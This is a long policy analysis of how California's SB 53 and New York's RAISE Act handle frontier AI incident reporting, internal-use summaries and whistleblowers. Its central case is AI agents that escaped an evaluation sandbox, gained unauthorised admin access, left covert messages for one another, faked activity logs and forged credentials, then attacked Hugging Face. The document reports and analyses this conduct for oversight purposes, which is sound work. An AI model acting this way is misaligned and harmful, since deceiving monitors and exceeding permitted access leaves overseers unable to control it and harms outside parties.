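The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls. The statute also requires that they used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, but it doesn't define the term. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably done so, since they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

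Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, an independent review by METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's technical report also describes forged credentials that its systems accepted as genuine. OpenAI could argue that fooling software is different from deceiving the people who run it. That argument is harder to make about faked logs, because logs are one of the main ways a developer can find out what its agents did.

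SB 53 excludes deception that subverts the developer's controls only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, concluding that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation the agents were taking part in. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skills on a set task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. OpenAI's account supports them, since it describes the agents' actions as unintended. KQED also notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment.

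The exclusion therefore probably doesn't apply here. It would apply if a developer tested whether a model would lie to its monitors, and the model did. The exclusion is sensible because developers provoke such behaviour on purpose, and would otherwise have to file a report whenever a test produced it.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, far less than mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. They also note that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so better hacking skills alone may be weak evidence of a material increase in risk.

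There is also a reasonable case that the incident did reveal a material increase in catastrophic risk. The statutory definition of that risk covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. Only the scale of harm fell short, and this element concerns the risk an incident demonstrates, not the harm it did. OpenAI called the capabilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and warned other companies to expect more sophisticated attacks in the near term, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

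OpenAI could reply that the models were running without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later tested the same tendency with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, it found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But SB 53 covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it, so safer products wouldn't settle the question. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

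On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told two Assembly committees at a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise says that the attack probably fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, which has since passed a similar law.

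Snow's statement is the best evidence of how California applies the law, but it may not be final. He spoke before METR and OpenAI published their detailed findings in late August, including the evidence about faked logs. The attorney general, not Cal OES, enforces SB 53 and has announced an investigation into the attack. Deception looks fairly well supported by the facts now public, and the case for the evaluation exclusion looks weak. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the attack demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, which a court could reasonably decide either way.

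Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the test is circular. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to greater danger, until they have the facts a report is meant to supply. Under SB 53, the developer has to answer these questions before it knows whether it must report. If it decides that it needn't, the state will usually never learn that the question arose. California knew about this case because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI came forward.

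At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. If the law covers almost nothing that has happened so far, a lack of reports can't show whether companies are obeying it.

### When a report would have been due

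If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been about 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, before either deadline, so a legal duty would not have sped up disclosure in this case.

However, OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before 20 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation that was using the board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days later.

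The table shows the deadlines that would have applied if each event had been reportable on its own. These deadlines are hypothetical for both states, since the earlier events probably didn't meet the current definition either.

| What OpenAI's staff found | Date | California deadline | New York deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | About 10 June | About 29 May |
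| An evaluation behind unusual network activity | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Administrator-level control of an internal service | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| A link to the attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

A law that covered serious containment failures even when they caused no harm could therefore have given California a report a month before the attack. The deadline would also have mattered. A report about the 5 July discovery would have been due in New York three days before the intrusion began, but in California not until a week after it ended. Such reports would not have stopped the agents by themselves, but they would have given officials a reason to ask what OpenAI was doing about them.

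The sequence also shows why it matters when the reporting clock starts. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications, although other staff had seen some of them. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's discovery. New York's "reasonable belief" test would make it easier to argue that the clock starts when the company has the facts, even if its leaders haven't connected them.

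### What a mandatory report would have added

A report that met the minimum requirements would have added little to OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The main addition is that OpenAI would have had to explain why the incident qualified, including how the attack demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Its public statements didn't have to address that legal question.

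KQED points out that a mandatory report would have gone to Cal OES, not to the public. In that respect, the voluntary announcement was more useful to outsiders. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, so officials may also have received information privately.

Much of the important information came later. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions they thought officials needed answered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what the agents had been asked to do, how OpenAI detected the breach, whether anything similar had happened before and when testing would resume. OpenAI's technical report in August, which runs to more than 30 pages, answered many of these. It disclosed the warning signs from May onwards and acknowledged that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Even if the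 attack had been reportable, this account would not have been required under SB 53, which requires only a short statement and makes updates optional.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problems. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their work but told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. The state could not have learned this from an SB 53 incident report.

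The best argument for a legal duty is that other companies, or the same company on another occasion, may say nothing. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by their own models only after OpenAI's announcement. At the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that the Hugging Face attack had prompted the company to review 141,000 of its test logs, in which it found three such cases. A duty to report incidents only once they are discovered doesn't help if nobody looks for them.

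### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow result, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. That describes the statute fairly, and few people would want a report about every stolen laptop. But it doesn't justify treating an autonomous attack by a developer's own models on another company as routine. In SB 53's findings, legislators said that incident reports would help the government respond if frontier models developed advanced capabilities that might threaten the public. The Hugging Face attack fits that purpose much better than it fits the law's four categories of reportable incidents.

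Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack because it had "multiple state pathways" that could have triggered it. This is plausible, since the bill would have required safeguards before training began and could have penalized property damage well below $1 billion. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did have security controls and the agents got past them by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

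Supporters of SB 1047 also argue more broadly that its veto delayed state AI policy. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought that policy forward by roughly two years. Calvin thinks California could by now have been working out how to run mandatory audits and what companies must do to prevent a loss of control. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna would prefer a federal AI safety institute with power to regulate reinforcement learning.

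Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but that the work wasn't finished because AI was changing so quickly. Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos made a similar point in the governor's defence, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The more useful question is therefore what an update should contain.

### Proposals for a better trigger

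Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked on 21 August that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls.

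According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined the incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, because of the word "could", conduct that had not yet caused damage. But it might not cover the earlier events inside OpenAI's own network, which would have provided the most useful warning. Unless the legislature also changed the incident categories, a developer might have to monitor for this conduct without having to report it to the state.

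Calvin welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was more critical of the industry, noting that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

Arnold and Llerena would make three larger changes. They would first remove harm as a condition for reporting, at least for the theft of a model's weights and loss of control. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but an incident without injuries or damage could have to be reported without it. Developers would report events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security measures.

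They would also make the law focus more on models that developers have not released. SB 53's incident categories already cover these models, and its report form includes a question about internal use. But companies may run their most capable models internally with fewer safeguards, long before the public has access to them. Covino and colleagues similarly propose standard rules for reporting incidents with internal models, specifying what a report contains, who receives it and when it is due.

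Finally, Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to write detailed reporting rules and investigate serious incidents. A longer form would not be enough, because officials can't always know in advance which details they will need. With investigative powers, they could have asked OpenAI about the matters that METR and Redwood agreed to leave alone.

These changes have drawbacks. A trigger that covers anything unexpected could bring a small office more reports than it can handle, and companies would struggle to know what counted. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, so a duty to report every attempt would be unworkable. A more practical rule might cover only models that actually gain unauthorised access to someone else's systems. This might produce few reports, since Anthropic's review found three cases in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. The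 rule would miss failures that stay inside a developer's network, which might need a separate test based on how much control the agents had gained.

Any expansion also gives companies a reason not to look too closely for problems, because they have to report only the ones they find. A monitoring duty like OpenAI's would help, but it is expensive. OpenAI said its own improvements took substantial engineering work and computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, the company argued that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but young companies often could not. Legislators could limit a monitoring duty to large frontier developers, although a smaller company's model might be just as capable of breaking out.

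Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to make reporting less burdensome. Only the most severe incidents would need a rapid response, and many others, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could have longer deadlines. Where a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account once it had resolved the problem or officials asked for one. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that the law didn't penalise those that searched hardest for problems. Anonymity is hard to reconcile with stronger powers to investigate, because officials can't follow up an incident without knowing which company was involved. It would work best for minor events, with named reports for anything as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

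### No change to the triggers so far

California's legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53's incident categories in 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the session, when it was already doubtful that a change could pass in time. Legislators did approve a different AI safety bill, SB 813, as MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported on 31 August. The Assembly had voted 67–6 for it the day before.

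SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety risks of AI systems. LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026) lists it as chaptered, meaning it has become law. The law adds a new chapter to California's Government Code, whereas SB 53's incident rules are in the Business and Professions Code. Its stated purpose does not include changing which incidents a developer must report, though independent assessors might discover problems that a developer missed.

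The gap was still a concern in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report also lists how to sort incident reports by importance among the early decisions that will shape how the law works.

New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the state could act at least partly without new legislation. The office could, for instance, ask for more than a short statement, or require developers to report containment failures outside the four categories. If it does neither, New York's 72-hour deadline will apply from January to the same narrow set of incidents as California's.

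## Confidential reports on internal use, and reports from employees

Developers often run their most capable models internally for months, with fewer safeguards, before anyone outside the company can use them. Arnold and Llerena think the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over its conduct before release. In a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

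Developers don't have to publish transparency reports for models they use only internally, so state officials will probably learn about these models from the company's confidential summaries or from an employee, unless there is a reportable incident.

### What the summaries must contain

Under SB 53, only large frontier developers have to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES doesn't have to agree to the schedule, so a company could report twice a year and defend that as reasonable.

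In New York, a developer can use a different schedule if the state's new office agrees to it. According to the National Law Review, summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter under the state's current guidance. The first full quarter under the RAISE Act ends on 31 March 2027, so that quarter's summary would be due by 30 April.

New York's statute requires developers to give the state only a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the full assessments stay with the company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* overstates this duty by describing it as filing "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks".

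Neither law specifies what an internal-use summary must include, although both list the required contents of a transparency report. A summary could apparently omit the model's name, the number of staff using it and any safeguards the company had switched off. However, a summary that hid an alarming result could violate the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The laws don't define "internal use" either, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development" of a model separately from its "use". A company could therefore argue that testing an unfinished model is development, and that its summaries need not cover the risks of testing. The state might then never receive an assessment of the kind of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The argument is not especially strong, since staff plainly use a model when they test it, but neither statute rules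 it out.

The summaries could still be more informative than incident reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that they might reveal surprising progress in AI research, or deceptive model behaviour that does not qualify as a reportable incident. Because the incident categories are narrow, a company may disclose these things to the state only in a summary.

### If a developer makes no assessment

A developer that made no assessment during a reporting period has nothing to summarise, and neither law requires it to tell the state that it made none. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous.

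The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework partly closes this gap, because the framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. A large developer that never assessed these risks could be fined, either for having an incomplete framework or for breaking the one it had published.

The developer still decides how often and how thoroughly to assess internal use. Suppose its framework promises one assessment a year, and only for models that pass a capability test. It could send the state one summary, send nothing in the other three quarters and probably comply with both duties. The framework must also cover reviews before the developer uses a model "extensively" internally, but the laws don't define that word, so the developer might decide that a model used by 50 researchers doesn't need a review yet.

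The objection therefore applies to companies that would prefer to do fewer or weaker assessments, though not to those that would like to avoid them altogether. It is hard to tell how strongly companies are tempted to cut back. Because the summaries are confidential, a bad result shouldn't frighten customers or investors, but a written finding that a model is dangerous could become evidence against the company if the attorney general sued. Arnold and Llerena report that METR also sees a benefit in regular reporting that is unrelated to secrecy, which is that it reduces the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

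An official who receives no report can't tell whether the company had no assessment to summarise or failed to report one. A simple improvement would be to require a report every quarter regardless. The developer would list the frontier models its staff had used, state whether it had assessed each one and explain any omission. New York's office could probably require this by regulation, but California's legislature would have to change the law. To improve the assessments themselves, the legislature would also have to set a minimum standard for them.

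LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger to the public. If managers know that an internal model is dangerous, the company can stay silent as long as it hasn't formally assessed the risk or had a reportable incident. California instead protects some employees who choose to report the danger.

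### Which employees can report, and what

SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but the boundary is unclear, and a narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or even just the part of it that deals with catastrophic risk.

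A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security. The whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident separately, and their definition includes the theft of a model's weights if it causes any loss of property. Anyone who protects the company's data could then be responsible for addressing the risk of such an incident. Courts may have to decide which reading is right.

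Covered employees may report the developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The danger can come from any foundation model, so an employee of a frontier developer can warn about a model below the compute threshold.

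California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations to government agencies or managers. SB 53 makes this older law more useful by placing new legal duties on developers. Any employee can now report that a large developer has skipped a test it promised in its framework, misled the public about its safeguards or failed to report an incident. Such reports could also help check internal-use summaries, because employees may know that an assessment took place or should have.

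| Person | Reporting a violation of SB 53 | Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for safety risks | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by the general law | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Not protected by SB 53 |

LawAI considers the exclusion of contractors a serious weakness, because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

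These provisions could have protected an engineer at OpenAI who noticed in June 2026 that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. If the engineer reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking its own framework, California law would have protected a report to the attorney general, whatever the engineer's job. If OpenAI was following its framework, the law would have protected the report only if the engineer's job involved safety risks and the engineer had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A fear that the agents might break into another company and steal some data would not have met that second condition.

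### Anonymous reports and protection from retaliation

Large frontier developers must provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to raise these concerns anonymously. The company must update each employee who makes a report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

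The law doesn't specify who should run this process. LawAI worries that employees might not trust one run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint. It also thinks companies could often work out who made a report, particularly if only a small group could use the channel, and notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

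An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous process, but needs "reasonable cause" for that belief to have a claim under SB 53's retaliation provision. Someone who sincerely reports a danger on weak evidence could therefore use the process properly, lose their anonymity and their job, and have no claim under that provision.

Employees who do qualify have fairly strong remedies:

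- They can ask a court for an immediate order to stop the retaliation, and the order stays in force during an appeal.
- When deciding whether to grant a temporary order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up.
- If they show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.
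- If they win, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

Under California's general labour law, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a large developer's other violations of SB 53. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is negligible. LawAI thinks damages from a lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent. But Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, which are typical in whistleblower law. Employees may have to seek those under other California laws, as SB 53 expressly allows.

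### Critics and defenders of the narrowed law

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced this list with the much narrower category of covered employee. Wiener told the outlet that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had taken part in them. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

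Critics thought little remained of the protections originally promised. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing concerning. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and let them report any safety hazard.

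Under SB 53, employees with the special protection can report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. Wiener was therefore right when he told the outlet that the law applies both before and after harm. The outlet's comparison table wrongly shows SB 53 giving no protection before harm occurs. Its article also wrongly treats the four kinds of critical safety incident as the only things an employee can report, when they help determine which employees have the special protection. Rosenberg's remark about a crystal ball is also an exaggeration, since an employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to prove it.

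The criticism of the harm threshold is much stronger. LawAI observes that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths might have no protection under SB 53 unless the company had also broken the law. Nobody can estimate the casualties from a new kind of accident that precisely, and an employee who isn't sure may decide to keep quiet. Luskin contrasts the threshold with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill in Congress that would cover contractors and require only a good-faith belief in a possible violation or security vulnerability.

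Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise, telling the Public Press that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to journalists, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect those. It protects reports to officials and within the company, and it exempts employee reports from public-records requests. Protecting contractors who went to the attorney general would therefore have posed limited risk to trade secrets.

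Wiener also argued that SB 53 broke new ground by protecting people who report dangerous practices that may be legal. Similar protections already existed in other industries, as the Public Press pointed out, but SB 53 did add to the protections at California's AI companies. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that criticises the whistleblower provisions from the other direction, stresses that California already had significant general protections. But those protections apply to reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law.

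The protection is therefore real but narrow. It is least helpful to contractors, employees outside safety work, and anyone worried about serious harm below the catastrophic threshold. It is also unclear what would happen after a report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene against a danger that isn't illegal, so an employee could take a considerable personal risk without changing anything.

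### New York relies on its general whistleblower law

The final text of the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, contains no whistleblower protection comparable to California's. This omission matters less because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, and significant harm to one person can be enough.

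An outside tester who discovered a deadly flaw in a model might therefore have better protection in New York than in California. But New York's AI law does not require companies to have an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. The state's general whistleblower law may also help relatively few people at frontier developers, since such protection usually depends on which state's law governs a person's employment, and many of these companies are based in California.

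New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited reports without waiting for the RAISE Act to take effect. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes an industry-wide alert in which she encouraged workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. She can already act on some of these complaints under data-security and anti-hacking laws.

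### Few signs of use in 2026

There is little public evidence that anyone has used California's channels. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for its reporting portal, invites companies to submit internal-use summaries but doesn't give the number received. No developer appears to have announced submitting one. A large developer on the default three-month schedule would have had to submit three by early October 2026, if it had assessments to summarise.

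Outsiders can't be sure how many companies should be filing. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. But Anthropic had published a compliance framework the month before, which suggests it expected the law's requirements for large developers to apply to it.

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information from the employee reports the office has reviewed. SB 53 requires no equivalent report on internal-use summaries, so the public may never find out how many companies sent them.

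## What the state agencies do with the information

Developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries to California through an online portal at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public. The law's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what the office should do if a report is alarming.

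The section has no provision for reviewing internal-use summaries. Cal OES only has to give developers a confidential way to submit them, protect them from unauthorised access and limit them to staff with "a specific need to know". If Cal OES filed the summaries without reading them, it would defeat the purpose of collecting them but probably wouldn't break the law.

### Who else can see the reports

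California's Public Records Act lets anyone request documents from state agencies, but incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports are exempt. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how AI agents broke into a company could help someone repeat the attack. But the exemptions also keep outsiders from seeing whether Cal OES understood a report or acted on it.

Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Officials never have to share anything, but the requirement to consider these risks doesn't give the developer a veto. If a company reported that one of its models had deceived its monitors, Cal OES could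 forward the report to CAISI the next day.

SB 53 gives no similar permission to share internal-use summaries. Because of the need-to-know rule, the summaries will probably stay within Cal OES, and the legislators who wrote the law might never see them. New York's office may, at its discretion, send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a close paraphrase of the statute. Narayan argues that New York could share safety reports nationwide without new legislation. A large developer will probably write much the same summary for both states, so from 2027 California's legislators may be more likely to learn its contents from New York than from Cal OES.

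Both states also allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved. Cal OES can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are roughly equivalent to California's or stricter. The standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so a developer could comply with SB 53 without telling the state about an incident. New York requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of any such report when it informs federal authorities. This difference has little effect yet, because no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) pointed out in September.

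### What the public will learn

Neither state appears to have published a count of the reports it has received, and New York's reporting duties haven't begun. California's first official figures should come in an annual report from Cal OES to the legislature and the governor, first due on 1 January 2027. The public should be able to read each year's report, because the state's online tracker, California Agency Reports, has a space for a link to it on the page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

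The report must give "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, Cal OES may find it hard to describe incidents in much detail without identifying a developer. If it had received only one incident report, about a model that deceived its developer, almost any description of the event could identify the company.

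Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan doubts whether anyone is complying with SB 53. The annual report may not settle those doubts, because a total of zero incidents wouldn't show whether developers were complying. The number of internal-use summaries would be a much better sign of compliance, because large developers should have been sending them all year, whether or not anything went wrong. The report doesn't have to include that number, but Cal OES could probably publish it without revealing anything confidential.

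New York's annual report will cover more than California's. According to WRFA, it will be public and will summarise the incident reports received, comment on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the RAISE Act.

### California's yearly review of definitions

Another agency, the California Department of Technology, reviews which companies SB 53 should cover. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must tell the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology lists five things it has to take into account:

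- thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it;
- how simple the test is;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

If a federal law or regulation adopts its own definition, the department must follow it as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

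The review could lead to a better definition of a large frontier developer. The current definition is supposed to capture "well-resourced" companies, but it counts only revenue. The department could recommend counting investment as well, which would bring in heavily funded startups.

However, the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the attack on Hugging Face, is not among the three the department has to review. The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June, about six weeks before the attack. It also can't change the definitions itself. Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise them by regulation, but the final law leaves that to the legislature.

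### New York's new office

New York's reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and the department's head oversees it. IRMI notes that the office can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers broad. Cal OES has less power to make rules, since SB 53's reporting section lets it write regulations only to approve federal standards.

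Large frontier developers operating in New York must also register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, a company first sets up access to the state's portal and confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, then submits a disclosure statement. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership changes or the information in the statement changes materially. It must also pay fees, called "assessments".

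SB 53 has no register, so Cal OES must work out for itself which companies should be sending summaries. New York's registration requirement will give DIGIT a list, and if a company on it misses a quarterly summary, an official can ask why. The list will still depend on companies registering themselves, so a developer that concealed how much computing it had used could stay off it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, although they must report incidents.

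New York opened the portal in November 2026. The Paypers, a news site that covers the payments industry, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use the portal. A state spokesperson told reporters that New York could take action against companies that failed to register, but declined to say how.

DIGIT has had little time to prepare. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman would become DIGIT's deputy director and oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act. Gilman, a technology lawyer, was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Staff from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and the state promised to add more full-time employees over the following weeks and months.

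The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua. The figure is second-hand, so it may not be exact. A company needs nearly fifty times that much annual revenue to count as a large frontier developer. In September, the state had not announced how many people DIGIT would eventually employ.

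The table compares the two offices' powers and duties.

| | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Must review developers' incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| May share incident reports with other government bodies | Yes | Yes |
| May share internal-use summaries | No express permission | Yes |
| Keeps a register of large developers | No | Yes |
| Can make rules | Only to approve federal reporting standards | Yes, to implement the act |
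| Produces an annual report on | Incidents, anonymised and combined | Incidents, model safety and changes to the law |
| Can test models | No | No |

### Can officials check what companies tell them?

SB 53 allows Cal OES to receive, review, pass on and summarise reports. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT the same functions, along with registration and rulemaking. Neither law provides for government testing of models or entitles the agency to run a company's model, inspect its logs or question the engineers who investigated an incident.

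DIGIT could try to obtain more through its power to make rules. But that power is for implementing the act, and a company ordered to hand over an unreleased model could argue that the rule created a new duty. A rule requiring longer or more frequent reports would be much easier to defend.

Officials can still find contradictions by comparing documents, without examining the model. For example, a company's framework might promise constant monitoring of its AI agents, while an incident report describes a week when nobody monitored them. Employee reports could expose other contradictions. But comparing documents won't reveal an honest mistake in a company's tests if the company repeats the result in every document.

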